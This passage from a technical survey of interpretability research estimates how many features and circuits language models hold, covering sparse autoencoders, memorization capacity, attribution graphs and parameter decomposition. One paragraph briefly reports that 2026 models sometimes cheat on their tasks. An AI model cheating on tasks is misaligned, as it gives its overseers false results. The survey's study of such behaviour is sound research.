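Later work has mostly applied moderately sized dictionaries to more models and more layers. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, with 64 active per token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Most of its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 260,000 latents, and the largest, at four layers of each model, have about a million. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, and said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covered models with up to 35 billion parameters, using dictionaries of at most 131,072 latents.

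The dictionaries in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) have only about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, so reaching the millions in the title requires adding dictionaries together. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three models studied, three dictionaries of the larger size at each of its 28 layers add up to 5.5 million latents.

Sums like this count many features more than once. A direction written into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the dictionary of each layer in between can learn it again. When McDougall and colleagues combined latents from several layers to start training a multi-layer autoencoder, they had to filter out duplicates because many latents represented more or less the same concept as others.

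Researchers have also trained autoencoders on much larger models. The interpretability company Goodfire released two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. In February 2026 it described one for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. One layer's activations on three billion tokens took up 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire used the autoencoder's latents to steer the model's reasoning as it generated text, but did not report how many latents there were. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear only about three times in this data, which is probably too few for an autoencoder to learn it, however many latents it has.

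### From counts to estimates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most quoted estimate of the true number in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), where he wrote that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". The essay contains no calculation. Its figure of over 30 million features already found in Claude 3 Sonnet includes the dead latents.

The frequency rule gives similar or larger figures. Suppose a model learns every concept that occurs at least a thousand times in ten trillion tokens of training text. The rarest of these concepts occurs once in ten billion tokens, so a dictionary would need about ten billion live latents to find it. But the rule comes from dictionaries with 1 to 12 million live latents, and nobody has tested it at anything like a thousand times that size.

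Informal estimates based on a model's size are lower. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, three of them differ by a factor of about 60:

| Assumption | Calculation | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the features takes as many parameters as the model has, at one per dimension | 70 billion / 8,192 | 8.5 million |
| The number of features grows as the square of the width | 8,192² | 67 million |
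| The model has memorized 6 billion bits, at 12 bits per feature | 6 billion / 12 | 500 million |

The lowest figure assumes that every feature direction takes up its own parameters. That figure is not a real limit, because in the theoretical constructions the directions can be random and the network never has to list them.

The middle figure matches the rough limit on how many new features one layer can compute. But a model of this size typically has about 80 layers, and the residual stream at its midpoint collects the output of 40. If each of those 40 layers contributed 67 million new features, the total would be 2.7 billion, although how many the stream can store also depends on how many are active at once.

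The highest figure is based on guesses for both the amount memorized and the 12 bits per feature. It is also based on counting each memorized item as a feature. A model might instead store a fact as a connection between existing features, so memorizing more facts would not require more features.

### Splitting and absorption

So far, the number of live latents has not leveled off as dictionaries have grown. It eventually would if autoencoders were gradually uncovering a fixed set of features. Shi and colleagues report that the number of live latents in transcoders, close relatives of autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, increased with dictionary size, while the number of components found by splitting the weights stayed flat.

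Some of the growth comes from features that smaller dictionaries missed. The two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. But much of it comes from splitting. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

The eleven may be real distinctions that the model makes, but splitting can also happen when there are no such distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features, each forming a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two, presumably because the extra latents reproduce some of the random scatter within each cloud. This would hold even with unlimited data,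 so the training objective can favor 1,000 latents when the data has only two features.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the source of the base64 example, trains a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder explained 55 percent of the variance of those directions with only 2,304 latents, using about four for each direction. There are more than a trillion ways to choose four latents out of 2,304. If an autoencoder can lower its penalty by giving a common combination its own latent, it won't run out of combinations at any practical size.

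A related problem, absorption, changes what a latent represents. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1. An accurate dictionary has a latent for each, so "short" activates both, for a total penalty of 2. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty to 1.41, the length of the combined direction, by changing the "short" latent's direction to the sum of the two and leaving the S latent inactive on that word. It still reconstructs the activations perfectly.

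Chanin and colleagues found this in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words starting with S was generally accurate but did not activate on "short". A latent for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Removing that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, while removing any other had little effect. Across many dictionaries, the team measured average absorption rates of up to about 35 percent on such spelling tasks, and the rate rose with dictionary size. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, avoided that rise in one comparison, but they impose a hierarchy that the model may not have.

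Small dictionaries can undercount features, because an autoencoder with fewer latents than features can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together. No dictionary size is known to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The count also depends on the training objective. In an experiment by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction, while one trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used two. Changing the activations along that direction hardly affected the output, except at the first token.

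### Different runs, different latents

Because training starts from random numbers, the same autoencoder trained twice on the same data may find different concepts, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). How much the results differ depends on the dictionary. In one test that Shi and colleagues cite, two runs had 3,072 latents each, and 94 percent of the first run's latents had a close match in the second.

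Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of a population, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. If the two runs were independent random samples of the model's features, an overlap of 94 percent would imply a total of only about 3,270 features. That is hard to believe, because the same researchers worked with a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. Both runs evidently pick up the features that are easiest to find, so their overlap is little help in estimating how many remain.

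Gerasimov and colleagues studied the latents that don't reappear from run to run. In their experiments, the stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to superficial patterns, and removing any one of them had little effect. However, they lay in subspaces that did reappear across runs. Different runs may therefore represent the same information in different coordinates. If so, the number of these latents is not a property of the language model itself.

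### Features that form curves

Some features are curves rather than single directions. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles, and Gurnee and colleagues found a curve that represents the number of characters in a line of text. A curve like this is one feature with a continuous value, but an autoencoder can only describe it with many directions.

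A circle of radius 1 shows why the number of directions has no natural limit. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. A point halfway between up and right needs two of them, each at 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41. If that point had its own latent, the penalty would be only 1. Adding latents around the circle therefore keeps improving the objective, by less each time, until the latents are so close together that the remaining error no longer matters. The final number depends on the penalty and the size of the dictionary, not on the model.

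Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the autoencoders needed far more latents to represent each curve than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. It is unknown how much of a large dictionary such curves use up.

### Dark matter

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It can be large even in recent open dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, both for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary with 38 latents active per token left 23 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one with 76 left 19 percent.

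If the remainder consisted only of undiscovered features, sufficiently large dictionaries would remove it. Engels and colleagues measured it for a layer of Gemma 2 9B. As Shi and colleagues report, the unexplained share closely followed

0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317,

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for a million. For a billion latents, it would still be 19 percent. The constant is an extrapolation, so it does not prove that a floor exists, but it does suggest that making dictionaries longer is an inefficient way to explain the rest.

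Some of the error comes from the method, because the activity penalty makes autoencoders underestimate how active each latent should be, even when its direction is right. Activations may also have a dense part, spread across many dimensions, that a short list of directions can't describe. The error is at least partly systematic, since a linear function of the activations could predict much of its size on each token, and larger dictionaries tended to fail in the same contexts as smaller ones.

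The unexplained share of the variance does not measure how many features are missing or how much they matter. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the directions for various concepts into two parts, one with only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Exchanging this small part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they exchanged the rest. A dictionary could therefore explain most of the variance and still leave out something important.

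### Good scores from nearly random dictionaries

It would help to have a test that separates latents that match the model's features from those that don't. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) checked several popular tests by handicapping the autoencoders. In some they fixed the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, in others they fixed the vectors that read the activations, and in the rest they let each direction move only slightly from its starting point. Everything else they trained as usual. Shi and colleagues report the following scores:

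| Test | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Another model predicts when a latent is active from a description of it | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A single latent indicates whether a named concept is present | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A dictionary with fixed random directions can match the model's features only by luck, but its latents can still be easy to describe and useful for editing. High scores on tests of these two qualities therefore don't show that a dictionary's latents are the model's own features. Showing that most of a dictionary's latents are interpretable doesn't verify a count of the model's features either.

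Despite these results, training does achieve something. The autoencoders with some parameters fixed still learned a good deal by training the rest. When the second test allowed five latents instead of one, full training helped more. Makelov and colleagues also found that a dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling GPT-2's behavior on the "Mary and John" exercise, where the researchers knew in advance which properties the model had to represent.

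### Evidence that does not use autoencoders

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for signs of superposition in how a model's error falls as the model gets wider. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more common than others, and varied how many features it represented.

With width D and no superposition, the toy model represents only the D most common features, so its error is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n, as words roughly do, this total falls only logarithmically as D grows. With strong superposition, the model represents all the features, and the error comes from interference between them. The average squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/D, so doubling the width halves the error.

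The researchers then measured four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted a constant for the part of the error that does not depend on model size. The remaining error fell as 1/D^0.91, where D is the model's width and the exponent is uncertain by ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47 percent of it. A separate calculation from published results for the Chinchilla models gave an exponent of 0.88. Both exponents are close to 1, and the error falls much faster than a logarithmic decline, which supports strong superposition.

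Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the output layer, where every token has a direction. With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions (D), these directions have to overlap, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap near 1/D. The toy model has no layers that process text, and wider models are usually deeper too, so some of the improvement with width may come from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the errors due to limited width and limited depth may shrink at similar rates.

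The theory offers another way, in principle, to estimate the number of features. The part of the error that comes from interference should disappear once a model's width (its number of dimensions) reaches the number of features. If tokens were the only features, this would happen when the width reached the vocabulary size, but if there are many more features, the error should keep falling beyond that width. The models in the study all had widths below 10,000, so their results are consistent with any number of features from tens of thousands upward.

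## An estimate for a trillion-parameter network

The LessWrong essay that describes language models as giant lookup tables offers an "extremely speculative guess" that a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits (10¹⁵). LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page, an index of posts on computing in superposition, dates the essay to 17 March 2026. The guess would allow up to about a thousand circuits per parameter, whereas Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that a network cannot perform more distinct operations than it has parameters.

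### A lookup table of shallow circuits

In 2019, the essay's author would have expected AI systems as capable as those of early 2026 to pursue goals relentlessly and exploit every loophole. The 2026 models do sometimes cheat on their tasks, but they seem to the author to try one strategy after another without fitting them into a larger plan.

The proposed explanation is that a model consists of a vast number of small circuits, like the entries in a lookup table. The circuits are shallow because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of steps. The model can chain them because they correct small errors and each takes the kind of input that others produce. A fast, highly parallel process selects which circuits run on a given input.

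The author expects the number of circuits to grow faster than the network's width, and cites Hänni and colleagues for growth as a power of the width. A dense transformer, which uses all its weights on every token, has about 12D² weights per layer, where D is the width. (For the largest GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288, this gives 174 billion parameters, close to the actual 175 billion.) A trillion parameters in 100 layers therefore means a width of about 29,000. The square of that is 8.4 × 10⁸ and the cube is 2.4 × 10¹³, so a quadrillion circuits is more than the cube of the width, while the constructions for whole circuits reach only the square.

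The neurons would have room for the outputs of a quadrillion circuits, because among 10¹⁵ random directions in 29,000 dimensions, a typical one overlaps its nearest neighbor by only about 0.05. The objection to the guess is that the circuits also have to fit into the weights, whose capacity does not grow exponentially with width.

### How much a parameter can hold

Parameters in large models often take up 16 bits of memory each, so a trillion of them can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Trained networks hold much less. Researchers measure how much a network holds by training it on data that it can only memorize.

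Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a version of their test in which a program generates people with random attributes and fills in a short biography template for each. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, take about 47.6 bits to specify. The capacity is the number of these bits a model trained on the biographies has learned, divided by its number of parameters.

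Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters could store the attributes of 42 billion made-up people. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recounts that models that saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 stored only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made little difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

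In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks of the GPT-2 design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and it contains no pattern that could help a network predict it. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down all the sequences using the network's predictions. The number of bits this saves is the amount the network has memorized.

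As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a network with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the networks used little of the extra precision for storage.

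The difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from what each method counts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) trained networks on facts about made-up people and scored the same networks in two ways. At 16-bit precision, the method of Morris and colleagues gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as a count of six attributes per person, because it also counts anything else the network retains about that person. If the ratio is similar in other experiments, it accounts for the whole difference. These networks stored 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter by the Morris method at 10 and 25 million parameters, but only 2.5 to 2.7 at 50 million.

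Other experiments have given lower figures. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model (here Qwen2.5-1.5B). This figure came from the largest dataset tested, so the true capacity may be higher. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers that had to learn one random answer for each four-token input.

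Training may not find the weights that store the most, so these measurements are lower bounds on capacity. They also come from small networks, so applying the figure of 3.6 to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000 from the largest network in that experiment.

Indirect evidence suggests that storage keeps growing with network size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts of varying obscurity. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91 percent of the variation between models. Because the paper measured accuracy rather than bits stored, its result does not confirm any particular capacity per parameter.

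### Dividing the bits among circuits

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. If the network holds T circuits and each takes b bits to specify, then T × b cannot exceed this total. Otherwise, someone could encode a message in the choice of circuits and read it back from the network's behavior, storing more in the network than it can hold. The argument applies to independent circuits, meaning that knowing some does not help specify the others.

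| What counts as one circuit | Bits each | Most that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no choice | 1 | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| One parameter | 3.6 | 10¹² |
| The AND of two features | 36 | 10¹¹ |
| 100 parameters | 360 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 parameters | 3,600 | 10⁹ |
| 10,000 parameters | 36,000 | 10⁸ |

The third row uses Adler and Shavit's counting bound, under which computing M features takes on the order of M log M bits. They do not specify the constant factor. If it is 1, solving M log₂ M = 3.6 × 10¹² gives M ≈ 10¹¹, or about one computed feature for every ten parameters.

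The ceilings in the last three rows are the number of parameters divided by the size of a circuit. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter cancels out if each weight in a circuit needs as many bits as a weight in the network can hold. If the circuits needed 16-bit weights and the network could store only 3.6 bits per parameter, each of these three ceilings would be 4.4 times lower.

If a quadrillion independent circuits shared 3.6 × 10¹² bits, each would have 0.0036 bits. That is enough for one yes-or-no choice per circuit only if no more than about one choice in 3,700 differs from the rest. Even if the network used all 16 bits of every parameter, each circuit would have only 0.016 bits.

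The guess of a quadrillion is a correct upper bound on the number of independent circuits, but it is far too loose to be useful. It is 1,000 times the number of parameters, 10,000 times the ceiling for pairwise ANDs and 100,000 times the ceiling for circuits of 100 parameters.

The ceilings vary mostly because nobody knows how large a typical circuit in a real model is. Storing the attributes of one made-up person takes about 24 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, while a circuit that carries ten values through ten layers has about 1,000 weights. Measured capacities vary less, from about 0.8 to 3.8 bits per parameter in networks with 16-bit or 32-bit weights.

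### When several circuits are active

Dividing up the bits leaves out interference between circuits, which lowers the number of circuits that known constructions can fit. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, the maximum number of circuits is D²/(z²d²), where d is the width of a circuit and z is the number active at once. If the dense network above, with 100 layers of width 29,000, holds circuits of width 10 that run through all its layers, each circuit has about 10,000 weights.

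| Basis | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| Parameters alone | 100,000,000 |
| Construction, one circuit active | 8,400,000 |
| Construction, ten circuits active | 84,000 |
| Extrapolation from the rotation test | 34,000 |
| Separate neurons for each circuit | 2,900 |

The first figure is about twelve times the second because a transformer layer has about 12D² weights, while the construction uses one D × D matrix per layer. The rotation figure assumes the construction works as long as T(d/D)² stays below 0.004, as one of its designers reported for a much smaller network.

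If more than 54 circuits are active at once, the formula gives fewer circuits than would fit if each had its own neurons, so this method of superposition would have no benefit. Real models may well have more than 54 active at once. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 64 latents active on each token, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 300. If each active latent were the output of a different circuit of this size, the models would have to use a better packing method. But several latents may belong to one circuit, and many circuits may be narrower or much shorter than these.

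The number of circuits active at once affects how much of the information limit a particular construction can reach, but not the limit itself. As more circuits become active, Gibson's exact construction loses capacity per parameter more slowly than the formula implies, but it needs a deeper network.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many very large models use a mixture-of-experts design. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Because the other experts do not run on that token, the model needs much less computation per token than a dense model of the same size.

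*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the dimensions of one such model with 688 billion parameters. It has 61 layers of width 7,168. A typical layer has one shared expert that always runs and 256 selectable experts, of which the router selects eight for each token. Each expert has 2,048 neurons and about 44 million weights, so the selectable experts account for about 676 billion of the parameters. For each token, 33 billion parameters are active. With about 375 selectable experts per layer instead of 256, the same design would have a trillion parameters, still with about 33 billion active.

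The upper limit on the number of circuits depends on all trillion parameters, because an expert's weights still store what it learned when it isn't running. The evidence on stored facts supports this. According to *Saying, Not Knowing*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixture-of-experts models keep nearly all of the expected capacity. Li found that in such models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in factual knowledge, while active parameters explained 41 percent.

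On a single token, though, the model can use only the circuits in its active weights. If it held 10¹⁰ circuits of 100 parameters each, it could use at most about 3.3 × 10⁸ of them per token.

Routing should also reduce interference. Most of the noise in Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction comes through the weights of inactive circuits. An expert that isn't running adds no noise, so only circuits in the selected experts can interfere with one another. A mixture-of-experts model might therefore come closer to the information limit than a dense one.

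The router has to choose experts using noisy activations, and if it leaves out the right expert, the circuit is missing entirely. A circuit that many kinds of input need must either be in a part of the model that always runs or be copied into several experts. Ten copies use ten times as many parameters as one but still count as only one circuit.

### Shared parts and general rules

Circuits that share parts take fewer bits to specify. Suppose a network has a library of a million parts, each with 1,000 parameters. The library takes up a billion parameters, a thousandth of the network. A circuit that chains ten of these parts uses 10,000 parameters, but recording which ten it uses takes only about 200 bits. The remaining capacity would hold about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ such circuits, compared with 10⁸ if each had its own 10,000 parameters. A quadrillion circuits would still exceed the network's capacity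 by a factor of more than 50,000.

The count can be higher if the network doesn't have to store which parts belong together. In the lookup-table picture, one circuit's output can be another's input, so a billion circuits would allow 10¹⁸ ordered pairs. Counting each pair as a circuit would give a total a thousand times the guess, but the pairs would not be independent, because the billion original circuits would determine all of them.

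The choice of experts leads to similarly large numbers. There are about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ ways to select eight experts out of 256, so there are about 1.7 × 10²⁹ routes through just two layers of A.X K2. In the discussion below the essay, its author said they mostly thought of one pass through the network as one circuit. If every route through the network counts as a different circuit, the guess of a quadrillion is far too low. It is an upper bound only on circuits that the network has to store separately.

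A general rule can also replace a long list of separate answers. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. For the prime 113, there are 12,656 problems, and the networks were trained on half of them. If the answers were random, memorizing that half would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the measured 0.785 bits per parameter. The smallest networks that solved nearly all the problems, including those not used in training, had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters. Counting one circuit per solved problem would give more than 12,000 circuits, although the networks had evidently learned something more general.

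This kind of compression works for skills but much less for unrelated facts. Li cites an estimate that models' ability per parameter, measured on standard benchmarks, doubles about every three and a half months. But across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can reproduce. Better training may therefore fit more skills into a trillion parameters, but not many more facts.

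### Millions of circuits or a quadrillion

Amodei gave a much lower figure in the April 2025 essay on interpretability, writing about efforts to automate the search for circuits that "we expect there are millions within a model". The essay doesn't give the model's size or explain how Anthropic arrived at the figure. It reports that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand.

Five million circuits spread over a trillion parameters would have 200,000 parameters each. That number of circuits is well within the information limit, which would allow 100 million circuits of 10,000 parameters. It is also below the 8.4 million circuits of width 10 that the noisy construction allows when one circuit is active, but far above the 84,000 it allows when ten are active.

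Amodei's figure and the quadrillion differ by a factor of 100 million or more, perhaps partly because they refer to different things. One of Amodei's examples is a "located within" circuit, which activates a feature for Texas when the model reads about Dallas. If the same circuit handles other cities, it is still one circuit, but a count of individual facts would include each city separately. A million circuits that each used 10,000 separately stored facts would contain ten billion smaller circuits, which is as many as fit in a trillion parameters at 100 parameters each.

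Both the quadrillion and the millions are guesses about what training has produced. The ceilings follow from a circuit size and a capacity per parameter. They set a maximum number of independent circuits but no minimum, because a trained model may use much of its capacity for memorized text or copies of the same circuit, or leave it unused.

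## Recovering the stored circuits from a trained network

The parameter count limits how many circuits a network could hold, but researchers have to extract the circuits to find out how many it does hold. They have traced the steps behind single outputs, split trained weights into parts, and trained networks whose circuits are easier to read. Nobody has yet used any of these methods to list all the circuits of a language model, even a small one.

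### Tracing one output

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the neurons with units that are easier to interpret and then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which units led to a particular output.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates all the neuron layers together. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many latents and a penalty on their activity. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the neuron output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

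When the researchers put the largest transcoder into the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token as a fixed quantity, and fix the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) at their values in the original model. With these corrections, the network gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

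With these quantities fixed, the latents affect one another linearly. The link from latent s to a later latent t has strength aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of t. The strengths of the links into t add up to its total input, so the graph traces every active latent to earlier latents, input tokens and errors.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. The researchers keep the parts with the most influence on the output, group latents that play similar roles, and test the result by changing those latents in the original model. Pruning makes the graph less complete. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, while a version with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

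Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skipped the Texas step. The researchers then suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step affected its answer.

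Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. Even in the case studies, they explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The case studies show that particular mechanisms exist but don't indicate how many others there are.

### Why the graphs do not add up to a list

Part of the trouble is the transcoder's error. For Haiku it was 21.7 percent, with an average of 235 latents active per token. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the input tokens through latents. The rest came from errors, which nobody can interpret. In another case, Haiku refused a prompt with scrambled spelling that asked for malware. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what caused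 the refusal.

Fixing the attention patterns hides why the model attended to one token and not another. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku correctly answered B. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, because that step worked by directing the model's attention.

By default, the graph also leaves out suppressed latents, because it includes only latents that were on. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which familiar names switch off. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know why these latents were off.

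Combining the graphs of many prompts also requires deciding which of them show the same circuit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and latents became more specialized as the transcoder grew. A person can group the "during" latents under one label, but this is slow and depends on judgment. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to have a language model group and label the latents, tested on 15 reference graphs from a single model. Automating this step makes the graphs quicker to read but does not fill in their missing parts.

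Finally, the corrected network matches the original on the given prompt but may work differently inside. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both networks, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew much larger over further layers, so long chains of steps in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

### Interference weights

A list of circuits would need links between latents that hold for every prompt. One part of each link, called the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. It is the dot product of the direction the earlier latent writes along and the direction the later latent reads along.

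Superposition makes almost all virtual weights nonzero because feature directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the spurious ones interference weights. For example, suppose the pentagon stores five features in two dimensions and the next layer only has to copy each feature. Copying needs five weights, one from each feature to itself, but all 25 virtual weights are nonzero, so the other 20 are interference.

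In a large model, interference weights can hide the real ones. In a layer of width 8,192, a latent's direction overlaps by more than 0.05 with about 60 out of ten million random directions, and with about 6,000 out of a billion. A real connection of strength 0.05 would be hard to find among these overlaps.

Many interference weights have no effect because the two latents they connect are never active on the same input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two latents are active together. For a latent that promotes the names of games, this filtered out many unrelated concepts and left mostly sensible connections. But even a tiny virtual weight can rank near the top if its latents are active together strongly enough. The method also misses inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time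 as it.

The analysis works better when restricted to a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them. Most connections among these latents made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed latents for a sum ending in 5. The resulting diagram shows how the model adds across prompts, but it contains 2,931 latents for two-digit addition alone in the 18-layer model.

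Doing the same for a whole model requires a way to tell real weights from interference. Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of interference. It could be the difference between a virtual weight and the weight the model would learn if every feature had its own neuron, or it could be any weight that can be removed without making the model worse. Under either definition, researchers would have to test every pair of features. There are 9 × 10¹⁴ pairs for 30 million latents and 10¹⁸ for a billion, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will ultimately need billions. Researchers can't just discard all small weights, because real and spurious weights overlap in size.

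According to one paper, whether researchers can ignore interference weights "may be the pivotal question in whether global mechanistic analysis is possible". If they can, they only have to describe the real connections, and each feature may have few of those. Otherwise, every pair of features is a possible pathway.

Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights. These weights make the network's loss worse, or at least do not improve it, so training does not favor strategies that rely on them. But they want others to scrutinize this claim. Interference weights do affect what the network computes and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

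### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on the model's own weights, so it needs no replacement network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. It looks for components that add up to the network's parameters, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced later that year, splits each weight matrix into smaller pieces and tests them by switching them off at random.

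Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete, if small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ.

Each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, vᵢ, and writes along another, uᵢ. There can be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms that work on features in superposition. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces.

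To find the pieces, the researchers train them together with a second network that estimates, for each token, how important each piece is. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the piece, and 0 means that it does not. They then multiply each piece by a factor that can be anywhere between its importance and 1. Needed pieces stay fully on, while the others may be on, off or in between. Training pushes the pieces and importances toward values with these properties:

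- The model's output hardly changes when the factors are random.
- The output hardly changes when an adversary searches for the most damaging factors.
- The total importance is low, so that each token needs few pieces.
- No piece is important on more tokens than necessary.
- Δ is small.

The adversary is meant to rule out false explanations. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, each of which gives the right output when all the others are off. Together they would form a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. These components fail the adversary's test because switching on some of the supposedly unneeded ones ruins the output.

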